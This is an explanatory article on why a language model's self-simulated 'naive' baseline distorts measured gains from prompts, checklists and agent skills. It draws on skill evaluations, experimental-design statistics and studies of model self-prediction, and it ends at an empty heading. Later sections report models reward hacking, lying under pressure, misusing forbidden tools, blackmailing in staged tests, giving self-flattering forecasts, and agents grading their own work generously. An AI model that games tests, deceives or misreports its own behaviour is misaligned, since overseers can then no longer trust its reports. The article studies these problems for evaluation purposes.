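# Baselines that a language model simulates for itself in a comparison

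## Comparisons in which one model writes both answers

A self-simulated baseline is an answer that a language model writes as if it had received no help with a task, even though its context contains the help or a notice that a comparison is under way. People ask one model, in one conversation, for an answer without the help and an answer with it, and treat the difference in quality as the effect of the help.

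Take a letting agency that has written a checklist for reviewing rental contracts and would like to know whether the checklist does any good. Someone at the agency pastes it into a chatbot, adds a contract, and types:

> First give me a naive review of this contract, the one you would have written without the checklist. Then give me an improved review that uses the checklist. Score each out of ten.

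The model returns two reviews, with scores of 5 and 9. It had the checklist while writing both, so the comparison lacks the untreated arm it appears to have. The first review is the model's imitation of a reviewer without the checklist, and the same model might have written something quite different for a person who pasted in only the contract.

The *treatment* is whatever is being tested, which can be a prompt, a method, a document or a set of instructions. Here it is the checklist. The *baseline* is the answer or score that the treated answer is compared with. The *gain* is the treated score minus the baseline score, here 9 − 5 = 4. An *independent run* is an answer that a model produces in a fresh context containing nothing from the other condition.

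*Context* means all the text available to a model when it writes. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes the response itself in this definition. According to Anthropic's teaching material, a language model writes by predicting a likely next word. Each new word then joins the context, and the model predicts the one after. Every word of the naive review therefore depends on the contract, the checklist, the request for something "naive", and the part of the review already written. An instruction to ignore the checklist leaves the checklist in the context and adds more text that the next word depends on.

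Let *x* be the task, *t* the treatment and *c* the request for a comparison. An independent baseline is a draw from p(· | *x*), the model's distribution over answers given the task alone. A self-simulated baseline is a draw from p(· | *x*, *t*, *c*), or from p(· | *x*, *c*) if the treatment has not yet appeared. The treated answer's distribution changes too. An independent treated run is a draw from p(· | *x*, *t*), while the agency's second review is a draw from p(· | *x*, *t*, *c*, *ŷ*), where *ŷ* is the naive review the model has just written. The distributions in each pair might be close in practice, but the design does not ensure that they are.

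The definition therefore requires the model to write an answer as if untreated, with either the treatment or the comparison in its context. A prompt that asks for a naive review now and promises a checklist for later meets this definition. It contains no checklist text that could leak into the answer, but the model is still writing the "before" half of a before-and-after comparison. The answers can come in either order. If the model writes the improved review first, it has that review in its context as well when it writes the naive one.

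### Four designs that resemble it

The agency's prompt imitates a comparison between two independent runs. NVIDIA's evaluation system runs such a comparison with agents, which are language models that can use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. It runs an agent twice on each test case, once with a set of instructions installed and once without, so the agent doesn't have to simulate either condition. Each run has its own isolated sandbox, and the prompt, model, inputs and grading criteria stay the same.

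A real first draft is also easy to confuse with a simulated one. Suppose the agency asks for a review, receives it, and only then pastes in the checklist and asks for a revision. The draft is a real untreated answer, because the model wrote it with neither the checklist nor the comparison in its context. The revision may be a problem, because it starts from an existing text and so may differ from a review that the model writes with the checklist from the start. But if the agency says in its opening request that this is the rough version and a better one will follow, the draft is no longer a real untreated answer, because the comparison is already in the context.

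A model can also forecast a score without writing an answer. The agency might ask how many of the checklist's ten points the model would have caught unaided, and it would get a number but no review to grade. People make the same kind of forecast. In *Evaluating agent skills* (2026), BuidlGuidl, a group that builds tools for the Ethereum blockchain, describes rating eleven instruction files from "essential" to "low value" before running any tests. It put a file on secure programming at the bottom, and the agent later scored 90% with that file and 100% without it. Such a forecast can be right even if the forecaster could not have written the answers being scored.

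The last of the four is a call to a separate copy of the model. Coding agents can start *subagents*, which Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* defines as isolated instances of the model, each with its own context window, that do a task and return the result. Even if the main agent has the checklist in its context, it can give the contract to a subagent that doesn't. If the main agent's instructions reveal nothing about the checklist, the result is an independent run.

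Whether a subagent provides a clean baseline depends on what is in its context. According to Anthropic's documentation, a subagent normally starts without the earlier conversation, though its context isn't empty, and the main agent passes content to it only through the prompt it writes for the subagent. If that prompt says "review this naively, without the checklist", it reveals the comparison. Some subagents also start with a list of the other named agents in the session, where a name like "with-checklist" would hint at the comparison. Another kind of subagent, a *fork*, copies the whole conversation, so a baseline from a fork is self-simulated even though a different instance writes it.

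Text from the surrounding project can also reach the baseline. BuidlGuidl's agents always had a general instruction file in context, which listed the name and a one-line description of every instruction file under test. The baseline agents could see from it that one of these files was about a particular database library. BuidlGuidl judged this enough to nudge them towards the right tools, so it removed the list. The list seems to have had little or no effect, since BuidlGuidl's baselines averaged 40% in a first round, apparently with the list in place, and 42% in a later round without it.

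### Tests of agent skills

The files that NVIDIA and BuidlGuidl were testing are *agent skills*. A skill is a folder built around an instruction file, SKILL.md, which an agent loads when a task seems to call for it. To find out whether the agent does better with the skill than without it, the skill's author needs a baseline.

Anthropic distributes skill-creator, a skill for writing and testing other skills. Public Agent Wiki's *skill-creator skill (anthropics/skills)* reproduces its text as of September 2026. For each test case, the agent must start two subagents in the same turn. One gets the task and the path to the skill, and the other gets only the task. When the author is improving an existing skill, the baseline is the old version, which the agent snapshots before editing anything. While the subagents work, the main agent drafts assertions, or checkable statements about the output,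 such as "the chart has labelled axes". A grader marks each assertion as passed or failed, and a script computes the average pass rate in each condition and the difference between them. Optionally, a judge compares two outputs blind.

In *Improving skill-creator*, the announcement of this version, Anthropic says it uses separate agents because running tests one after another is slow and "accumulating context can bleed between test runs". The announcement includes no measurements of this effect. The concern also isn't limited to simulated baselines, since context left over from one test case could affect the next even if every run used the skill.

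Anthropic's skill-creator has separate instructions for Claude.ai, its chat site, where the model cannot start subagents. There, the model should work through the test prompts with the skill, one at a time, as a sanity check for a person to review. Anthropic concedes that this is less rigorous, because the model that wrote the skill is also running it with everything in context. The model should skip the baseline and the quantitative benchmark, since baseline comparisons "aren't meaningful without subagents" (as preserved on Public Agent Wiki). Agent Skills, the standard for these files, has a guide that instead recommends a separate session for each run when subagents are unavailable. Neither Anthropic nor Agent Skills suggests having the model simulate the baseline.

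At least one developer has published figures from something close to that. RI Brew Guy, in *Evaluations*, reports results for six skills meant for coding agents. Each skill had four test prompts, and each prompt had one run with the skill and one without. A single grader then checked every output against a list of assertions. With the skill loaded, the agent met every assertion for all six skills. The baselines varied a great deal:

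| Skill | Subject | Baseline pass rate | Published gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| rest-api-design | designing web interfaces for programs | 36% | 64 |
| multi-agent-git-workflow | version control when several agents share a project | 38% | 62 |
| structured-code-review | format of code reviews | 45% | 55 |
| cross-agent-review | one vendor's agent reviewing another's work | 84% | 16 |
| branch-promotion-discipline | moving code from development to release | 84% | 15 |
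| task-handoff-summaries | reports on finished work | 88% | 12 |

RI Brew Guy notes below the table on the site that the baseline arms ran in the same agent context as the treated arms, and that the coordinating agent had instructions not to consult the skill file when it produced the baselines. He calls this less clean than separate fresh contexts and promises to run the baselines as fully isolated agents in a second iteration. In late May 2026 the site still carried only the first iteration, and no isolated rerun seems to have followed.

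These baselines fit the definition because one agent produced both sides of a comparison it was told to run. RI Brew Guy does not state which arm came first, or whether the agent had already loaded the skill when it wrote the untreated answers, so it is unclear how much of the treatment the agent could see. This matters because an agent with the file's full text a few thousand words earlier in its context is in a different position from one that has only agreed not to open the file.

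The largest gap on a single test comes from RI Brew Guy's *rest-api-design evaluations*. The prompt asks for a review of a web request that moves money but lacks an idempotency key, a unique code that stops a repeated request from charging someone twice. The treated answer passed every assertion and the baseline passed none, and the developer concludes that untrained models "cheerfully ship" such requests. In *multi-agent-git-workflow evaluations*, the same developer concludes from a baseline score of 25% that a model without the skill tells an agent to merge its own work by default. Both conclusions are about how a model behaves without the skill, but each rests on a single baseline answer, written by the same model that wrote the treated answer.

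The claims could still be true. The test prompts deliberately target the distinctive opinions in each skill, so a competent answer might miss many of the assertions. The high baselines on three of the skills also suggest that the agent did not write badly every time it simulated the untreated condition. Gaps of this size also occur when the two conditions are run separately. After BuidlGuidl cleaned up its procedure, four of its skills scored 97% against a baseline of 42%, over five runs in each condition. Those four skills mostly supplied information the model was unlikely to have, such as recent changes to software libraries and the group's in-house conventions. On six skills about well-known standards, the baseline was 90% and the gain was only 6 points.

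A score of zero is a bit surprising because idempotency keys are well-documented practice. But it doesn't prove anything, since a model may leave out what it could have supplied if asked. BuidlGuidl saw this with one of its well-known standards, which dates from 2015. When an experienced colleague suggested better assertions, the agent without the skill failed two of them in all three runs. Only an isolated rerun of the payments test would show which explanation is right. The developer has published the raw outputs, so anyone can grade them again, but that would not change the conditions under which the agent wrote them.

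In the second round of BuidlGuidl's tests, the agents accidentally saw the assertions before starting work and then graded themselves. Baseline scores that had been 0, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10 rose to 10 out of 10 on every skill, and the measured gain disappeared. Answers written to fit the assertions and generous self-grading both contributed, and their effects can no longer be separated. These baselines came from separate runs, so they were not self-simulated, but the coordinating agent in a same-context evaluation could easily see the assertions too.

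### Why people take the shortcut

Running a real baseline takes extra time and tokens (the word fragments by which providers meter use), which is part of the reason one model may write both answers instead. Every subagent makes its own requests to the model, and Anthropic warns that subagents can start further subagents, so that one prompt produces a tree of them. The baseline can also take longer than the run it is compared with, because an agent without instructions needs more time to work out what to do. In the cleaned-up round at BuidlGuidl, an average baseline run took 365 seconds and about 27,000 tokens, against 217 seconds and 21,000 tokens with the skill. Adding the real baseline therefore more than doubled the tokens used in each test. A simulated baseline also uses tokens, but the agent doesn't have to read the whole project a second time.

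Convenience probably matters as much. Anthropic advises staying in the main conversation for small tasks because the overhead of delegating them outweighs the benefit, and a quick check of whether a checklist helps feels like a small task. A single prompt also returns both answers side by side.

Sometimes the tool makes a shared context unavoidable. RI Brew Guy says the context was shared because "sub-subagent dispatch" was unavailable, which suggests that the coordinating agent was itself a subagent and could not start others. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, used to have that limit. Around June 2026, the blog claudefa.st noticed that the official documentation still ruled out nested subagents although a new release had just introduced them. The current documentation allows them. RI Brew Guy does not name the tool used for the evaluation, so it is a guess that this limit in Claude Code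 was the cause.

In an ordinary chat window, the model cannot open a second conversation, but the user can. For a single contract, the letting agency needs one new chat, with the contract pasted in and no mention of a checklist, which takes a minute. Repeating BuidlGuidl's forty runs by hand would mean opening forty chats.

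## How a simulated baseline distorts the measured gain

The letting agency wants to know how much better the model reviews contracts with the checklist than without it. Suppose it has 100 contracts, and a lawyer has marked the worst clause in each. The agency could ask for a review of every contract in a fresh conversation, ask again in another fresh conversation with the checklist attached, and count how many reviews in each batch find the marked clause. The gain it is after is

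*G* = *T* − *B*

where *T* is the average score of the treated answers and *B* is the average score of the untreated ones, both from independent runs. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this kind of difference the average causal effect. It is the average result if every unit gets the treatment, minus the average result if none does.

The agency's single prompt produces two other averages. Call the average score of the simulated baselines *B̂* and the average score of the treated answers from the same context *T̂*. The measured gain is *T̂* − *B̂*. Subtracting the true gain and regrouping the terms gives the error:

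(*T̂* − *B̂*) − (*T* − *B*) = (*B* − *B̂*) + (*T̂* − *T*)

The baseline error, *B* − *B̂*, is positive if the simulated answers are worse than real untreated ones, possibly because of *contrast exaggeration*, where the model makes the two answers differ more than they would if it wrote each alone. It is negative if the simulated answers are better, perhaps because of *leakage*, where points from the checklist appear in the naive review. The treated error, *T̂* − *T*, is positive if writing one review first helps the model write the next, and negative if the model repeats its earlier mistakes.

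The numbers in this table are invented:

| 100 contracts | Untreated passes | Treated passes | Gain | Baseline error | Treated error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 62 | 70 | 8 | – | – | – |
| Shared context, naive reviews too weak | 45 | 72 | 27 | 17 | 2 | 19 |
| Shared context, checklist leaks | 68 | 70 | 2 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Shared context, both reviews weak | 55 | 63 | 8 | 7 | −7 | 0 |

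With weak naive reviews, the checklist seems more than three times as useful as it is, and nearly all of the error comes from the baseline. With leakage, a useful checklist looks almost worthless. In the last row, both scores are wrong by the same amount, so the gain is correct only by coincidence. Someone who sees only a shared-context result can't tell which row applies. Testing a thousand contracts would make the figure of 27 more precise but wouldn't move it towards 8.

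An error in the simulated baseline matters most when the gain is small. BuidlGuidl's six skills about well-known standards improved scores by 6 points over a real baseline, and a 6-point error in a simulated baseline could double that gain or eliminate it.

The choice between two reasonable-looking baselines can also change which model seems to benefit more. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) compares models by how much they gain from chain-of-thought, reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. It uses two baselines, one in which the model is asked to answer directly and one in which it is forced to. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two baselines would rank only about 81% of model pairs in the same order under strict scoring, even after averaging over ever more prompt wordings. Neither baseline is self-simulated,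 so the result can't be used to estimate the size of the agency's error.

The treated side needs care too, because how a model receives a treatment can affect its answers. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) compares giving a condition in a message before the task, in the same message as the task, and in an uploaded file. One condition produced varied answers when it came in a separate message, but the same answer every time when it came with the task or in a file. If the agency's staff will upload the checklist as a file, the independent treated runs should also supply it as a file, because otherwise *T* is the score for a slightly different treatment.

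### A correct average can hide wrong answers

The error formula contains only averages, so the baseline error can be zero even if the simulated reviews get many individual contracts wrong. Suppose the independent untreated reviews pass on 62 of 100 contracts and the simulated ones also pass on 62, but only 45 contracts are in both sets. Then each set contains 17 contracts that the other doesn't, so the two disagree on 34 contracts. Two random sets of 62 would share about 38 contracts on average, so sharing 45 isn't much better than chance. The simulated average is exactly right, but *fidelity*, how closely simulated baseline answers match independent ones item by item, is poor.

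This matters as soon as anyone looks below the total. Say that half of the contracts are short and half are long, and that the treated reviews are the same in both designs (the numbers are again invented):

| Contracts | Independent untreated passes | Simulated untreated passes | Treated passes | True gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 short | 40 | 23 | 45 | 5 | 22 |
| 50 long | 22 | 39 | 25 | 3 | −14 |
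| All 100 | 62 | 62 | 70 | 8 | 8 |

The agency would conclude that the checklist is excellent for short contracts and harmful for long ones, when it helps a little with both. The total is also correct only because of the agency's mix of short and long contracts. A branch that handles only short contracts would measure a gain of 22 out of 50 when the true gain is 5.

Cancellation like this happens in real evaluations. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a language model and a compressed version of it, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. In 145 of them the two versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. The median disagreement among the 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, 17.17% of the questions went from right to wrong and the same share went from wrong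 to right. That test had only 198 questions, and Singh warns that equal counts come up by chance more easily in a small test.

Some disagreement is normal even between two real baselines. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that rewording questions usually changed a model's accuracy by 5% or less, even though many individual answers changed. So the agency shouldn't attribute all 34 disagreements to the simulation. It would first need to know how often two independent untreated reviews of the same contract disagree.

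Research on simulated people has found the same gap between averages and individuals. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer a Bank of England survey in place of its real respondents, using their age, income and other details. At the most random setting they used, the model's average estimate of inflation was 9.1%, within half a percentage point of the human average. But the correlation between each person's real and simulated answers was only 0.05. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) finds that prompt changes that improve the match for individuals can make the overall distribution of answers fit worse.

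Realistic answers don't guarantee a correct gain either. Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared three models with an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. The realism of the simulated answers correlated only weakly with how accurately they reproduced the treatment effect, and choosing models or prompts for realism sometimes made the estimated effect less accurate. Li's models simulated people's answers rather than their own untreated answers, but the same problem can arise in both cases because a gain is a difference between two scores, and small errors in both scores can add up to a large error in the difference.

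### Within-subject and between-subject designs

Psychologists and economists have argued about a similar choice for decades. In a *between-subject* design, each participant gets only one condition, while in a *within-subject* design, each gets both, one after the other. If we treat each conversation as a participant, independent runs are a between-subject design and the agency's prompt is an unusual within-subject one. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn, 2012) describes experiments in which the two designs gave the same results and others in which they didn't.

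A between-subject comparison assumes no interference, meaning that one participant's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. A within-subject comparison needs three more assumptions, according to *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025). Every participant has to stay for both conditions, outcomes must not drift over time for other reasons, and the effect of a condition must not depend on which other conditions the participant gets, before or after it. This third assumption, called *causal transience*, is usually the hardest to meet. Holland gives a light switch as an example where it is plausible. Someone can learn what the switch does by flicking it on and off, because having been off a moment ago doesn't change how the lamp behaves when it is on.

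The agency's prompt could violate causal transience in both directions. If the model writes the naive review first, the treatment still to come must not affect that review, a condition economists call *no anticipation*. Any anticipation contributes to the baseline error. The naive review must also not affect the improved review that follows in the same context, a condition called *no carryover*. Any carryover contributes to the treated error. If the model writes the improved review first, anticipation can affect the improved review and carryover can distort the baseline.

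List advises researchers to protect the first answer by not telling participants about later parts of the experiment in advance. This is impossible with a self-simulated baseline, because the treatment or the comparison is by definition already in the context. People also change their answers when they see both conditions. In one experiment List describes, 36% of those who read one version of a car salesman's lie called it very unfair, compared with 18% of those who read two.

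The agency's design is also weaker than an ordinary within-subject experiment. A person who does the untreated condition first has not yet been treated, but a model simulating that condition already has the checklist in its context. The model is more like a patient in the control group who has taken the drug and agreed to act as if they hadn't. List counts it as a failure of compliance when members of a control group get the treatment by other means, and even a between-subject experiment needs compliance.

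### Why swapping the order isn't enough

The standard remedy for carryover is *counterbalancing*. Half the participants get the untreated condition first and the other half get the treated one first, in the hope that the carryover cancels out. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (Ho and Min, 2025) works out when it does.

Assume for now that nothing has affected the first answers. Comparing them across the two groups gives the true gain, *G*, just as a between-subject design would. Let *c*₁ be the average carryover from an untreated answer to a later treated one, and *c*₂ the average carryover from a treated answer to a later untreated one. Comparing the second answers gives

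(*T* + *c*₁) − (*B* + *c*₂) = *G* + (*c*₁ − *c*₂)

The usual analysis pools all the answers, and Ho and Min show that the result is a weighted average of these two comparisons. Unless the second answers get no weight, this average is correct only if *c*₁ and *c*₂ are equal. To continue the invented example, suppose treated reviews get 2 more passes when they follow an untreated one, and untreated reviews get 6 more when they follow a treated one. The second answers then score 72 with the treatment and 68 without it, a gain of 4. Averaging this with the true gain of 8 from the first answers gives 6, which is 2 too low. If the untreated review always came first, the gain would be 72 − 62 = 10, which is 2 too high, so counterbalancing does not reduce the size of the error in this example.

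Ho and Min require more than equal carryover. The first condition must also not change participants in any other way that affects their second outcome, unless the researcher can adjust for it. In Ho and Min's example, people who take a weight-loss drug may start to exercise more and continue after they stop taking it. Any general change between the first and second answers, such as improvement through practice, must also be the same for both conditions.

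Carryover is likely to be unequal. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains that some of a drug's effect may last into the placebo period, while a placebo is unlikely to affect the drug period. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, makes the same objection to relying on counterbalancing in psychology. Carryover in a language model's context seems just as lopsided. An improved review contains specific findings that the model can reuse in a naive one, whereas a naive review probably contains less that the model can use in an improved one.

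Counterbalancing can't correct a self-simulated baseline, even if carryover is equal in both orders, because the request for a baseline affects the answer even when it comes first. Suppose that asking for a "naive" review lowers the untreated score from 62 to 45 whether that review comes first or second. The baseline is then 17 points too low in both orders, so averaging them leaves the error unchanged.

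Greenwald's main remedy for carryover is to leave more time between treatments, so that a drug, for example, can wear off. Waiting doesn't help in a chat, because the earlier answer stays in the context however long the user takes to reply. Starting a new context removes it. Ho and Min also suggest discarding the second answers and analysing only the first. If the agency did that and removed every mention of the comparison from its prompts, it would be back to using independent runs.

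### Two runs from the same starting state

Researchers who study people often accept the risk of carryover because the alternative is expensive or impossible. Nobody can observe the same unit both with and without a treatment at the same time, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. A child who has spent a year on a new arithmetic course can't go back and spend that year on the old one. Giving each person both conditions in turn is an imperfect way around this, but each person then serves as their own comparison, so a crossover trial can in theory match the precision of a two-group trial with half the participants.

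It also shows how the effect varies from person to person. List sent male and female buyers to the same sports-card dealers. In a sample of six dealers, the offers to women were $10 higher on average, but only three dealers asked the woman for more. Two treated both buyers alike, and one asked her for less.

A language model can provide both advantages without the carryover. Answering a question in one chat doesn't change the model that answers in the next, provided the tool carries no memory between them, so the agency can give it the same contract twice from the same starting state. Anesti and colleagues make this point about simulated survey respondents, whom a researcher can always observe under any treatment. They write the effect on respondent *i* as

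τᵢ = *g*(*t* = 1; *x*ᵢ) − *g*(*t* = 0; *x*ᵢ)

where *g* is the model's output, *t* records whether the prompt includes the treatment, and *x*ᵢ describes the respondent. For the agency, *x*ᵢ would be a contract. Each contract serves as its own comparison, and the agency can see which ones the checklist helped with.

Both sets of runs should use the same model version and settings, because otherwise they don't start from the same state. Anesti and colleagues asked a series of OpenAI models for their view of current inflation without giving them any price data, and the average answer rose by about 3 percentage points for each year later that a model was released. Most models' output is also partly random, so one pair of reviews is a noisy measure of the effect on one contract, and the agency would need to run each review several times.

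Separate runs are already normal practice in some research. One experiment in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) collected 480 responses from four models under two conditions, each in an independent session so that earlier trials wouldn't contaminate later ones. Separate runs also avoid a task that models may be bad at. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) cites evidence that models do well on default versions of a task but significantly worse when they have to imagine a hypothetical variant. An independent untreated run gives the model the default task, while a simulated baseline asks it to imagine not having the checklist.

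A shared context is the right place to measure the treated score in one case, when the model will also be used that way. Greenwald argues that an experiment should resemble the situation its results are meant for, and people sometimes do encounter several treatments together. If the agency's staff will always ask for a naive review and then an improved one, *T̂* is the score they will get in practice. They should still subtract *B*, because the alternative to their routine is a model that has never seen the checklist.

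In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) used language models to predict whether shoppers would buy 40 grocery products at different prices. When the prompt gave only a price, the model inferred other things from it, such as that competing products cost more too, and the simulated demand first rose and then fell as prices went up. Stating in the prompt that the price was random made the predictions more accurate in every model tested. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the predicted purchase probability fell from 0.532 to 0.397.

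But Gui and Toubia wanted to predict what people would do, and knowing how the prices were set helps with that. The agency wants to know what the model does when it gets only a contract. Whatever the model assumes then is part of its untreated behaviour, so correcting those assumptions would change the baseline. Even Gui and Toubia sent each question in a separate request, so the answer at one price couldn't affect the answer at another.

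## Whether a model can predict its own answers

In its prompt, the letting agency asks for the review that the model "would have written without the checklist". This assumes that the model can predict how it would have answered. If it can't, the naive review is a guess, and the agency learns little from comparing it with the improved one.

In most tests of this assumption, a model predicts something about its own answer to a prompt, and researchers then check the prediction by giving the model that prompt in a separate context. Because the check uses an independent run, some of these tests come close to measuring fidelity. But a model that is bad at forecasting an answer might still be good at writing it.

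### Early tests

*Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang et al., 2023) introduced the term *hypothetical consistency*. A model is hypothetically consistent if, when asked a question such as "what would your response to *p* be?", it gives an answer that means the same as its actual response to the prompt *p*.

To measure whether a model can predict its own answers, researchers recorded how several GPT models continued 400 Wikipedia passages and 400 openings of everyday conversations. They then showed a model five continuations, each between one and six words long, and asked which one it would produce. One was its own, three came from other models, and one was the original text. Guessing gives 20%, and the three smaller GPT-3 models did no better. The largest, davinci-003, chose its own continuation 26% to 31% of the time on Wikipedia and 30% to 37%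 on the conversations. GPT-4 reached 59.9% on six-word continuations of the conversations. These models are now very old, and the test only asked them to recognise an answer, not to write one.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their own answers, such as the second character of a reply or whether they would choose the option that makes more money. The models had to respond without written reasoning. At first they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then *fine-tuned* the models (trained them further) on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour, and GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

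The main experiment compared each model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of a second model trained on the same facts. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama, was correct 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although the new training included no questions asking GPT-4o about itself.

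They suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then reads off the property. This would also explain why self-prediction failed on longer outputs, and a contract review is long too. Even after training, the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a response. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?" It was right about itself 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

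### The dispute over privileged access

Binder and colleagues concluded that models have *privileged access* to facts about themselves. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) gives the usual test for this, which is whether a model describes its own state better than another model does from the same prompt and output.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) objected that a model's answers might fit its own behaviour best even without special access, because every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. They tested 21 openly available models without fine-tuning. Some pairs of models differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

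Song and colleagues used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability and also asked the model which was better. If a model has privileged access, its stated judgements should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage, either here or in a second experiment on predicting words. The two measures also agreed poorly within a single model, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

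This doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, whose models also did poorly before fine-tuning. Other results suggest that models have some privileged access to their own workings. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) inserted patterns representing particular concepts into the internal activity of Claude models. The two best models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

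In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set a stricter standard by asking for evidence that a model represents its own internal states as such. They point out that Binder's models could have succeeded just by simulating their ordinary computation. This distinction doesn't matter for a self-simulated baseline, because the agency needs only an accurate simulation. But even the fine-tuned models in *Looking Inward* were wrong about half the time.

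### Forecasts that fit any AI model

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a much broader test between June and August 2026. They used nine evaluations:

- accuracy on knowledge questions
- giving up a correct answer when the user objects
- choosing a wrong answer because it carries more points, a form of *reward hacking*
- treating people differently by age, race or sex
- using a forbidden tool under pressure
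- lying under pressure
- breaking an airline's rules for a persistent customer
- handing that customer over to a human
- blackmail and similar acts in staged scenarios

The twelve model entries were six small and mid-sized models, plus two entries each for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, one with reasoning on and one with it off.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the second one, a condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is the share of correct answers in that subject that the model gives up under pressure. The model forecasts this rate for each subject. Blandfort and Pawar then compute the Pearson correlation between the forecasts *ŷ* and the measured rates *y*:

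*r* = cov(*ŷ*, *y*) / (σ_*ŷ* σ_*y*)

The correlation is 1 if the forecasts rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. A model that gives the same forecast everywhere scores 0. The correlation does not depend on the forecasts' overall level, so forecasts that are all 20 points too low can still score 1.

The measured rates are also noisy, with some based on only 20 questions, so even a perfect forecaster would score below 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this *noise ceiling* for each model on each evaluation. They simulated repeated measurements, calculated how well the repeats agreed, and took the square root of that agreement. They dropped results with agreement below 0.5, which corresponds to a ceiling below about 0.71. They also dropped cases where a model never misbehaved, because there was no variation to predict.

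The average correlations were:

| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

A model given only a description could barely predict its own behaviour. Seeing the exact items helped, but the median score was only 27% of the noise ceiling. Asking the model about AI agents in general worked at least as well (0.28 against 0.24, a gap that could be chance). Averaging what other models said about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than asking the model itself. Averaging the other models' measured behaviour scored 0.53.

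Self-forecasts did poorly even on the airline rules, where about 97% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. Similar behavior across models therefore doesn't fully explain the poor forecasts. It may explain them on the knowledge questions, where the figure was only about 4% and there was little specific to each model to predict. The frontier models were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, although the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a modest improvement.

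Seeing the items added a little information that the other models' behaviour didn't contain, mostly in two of the evaluations. Still, Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models mostly describe AI assistants in general. If a chatbot uses the same general picture to write a naive review, the agency will get a review that an average assistant might have written, whatever the chatbot's own habits are.

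Their experiment is quite different from the agency's, though. The models forecast rates over many cases and didn't write answers, and the experiment didn't compare any treatment.

### A flattering baseline hides part of a safety gain

The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was a lower forecast of harmful behaviour. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, the models forecast rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, and 9 points lower when they saw the exact items.

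Suppose a company tests an instruction that should stop an agent from using forbidden tools. In independent runs, the agent behaves safely 60% of the time without the instruction and 90% of the time with it, so the true gain is 30 points. Now suppose the company skips the runs without the instruction and instead asks the agent how often it would misuse the tools in them. The agent underestimates its misuse, forecasting 25% when the true rate is 40%. The simulated baseline is then 75% safe, the baseline error is 60 − 75 = −15 points, and the measured gain is 90 − 75 = 15 points, half the true gain.

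The numbers in that example are invented, but a forecast can be even less accurate. On the forbidden-tools evaluation, every model gave the same denial in every condition. If the company's agent forecast 0% misuse, the baseline would be 100% safe, and a useful instruction would seem to make the agent 10 percentage points less safe.

The 15-point shift is the difference between two forecasts, while the baseline error depends on how a forecast compares with real behaviour. With only a description, the forecasts were below the measured rates on all six harmful evaluations, by 2 to 42 points. With the items in view, they were too low on five and 15 points too high on the sixth, lying under pressure. The error would therefore usually make a safety treatment's gain look smaller than it is, but on lying under pressure it would make the gain look larger.

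Describing the behaviour more explicitly could make the problem worse. One Gemini model forecast an average reward-hacking rate of 75% from a vague description, and 0% from one that described reward hacking as picking the wrong answer for points. A safety instruction often names the behaviour it forbids, so having one in context might well have a similar effect, though Blandfort and Pawar didn't test this.

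For the agency's checklist, flattery would also shrink the estimated gain, by making the untreated model seem more competent. The models forecast higher accuracy for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 7 points when given only a description and by 2 when given the items. But with only a description, their forecasts for themselves were still 8 points below their real accuracy, so an agency that used those forecasts as its baseline would overestimate the gain.

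### Two benchmarks of self-prediction

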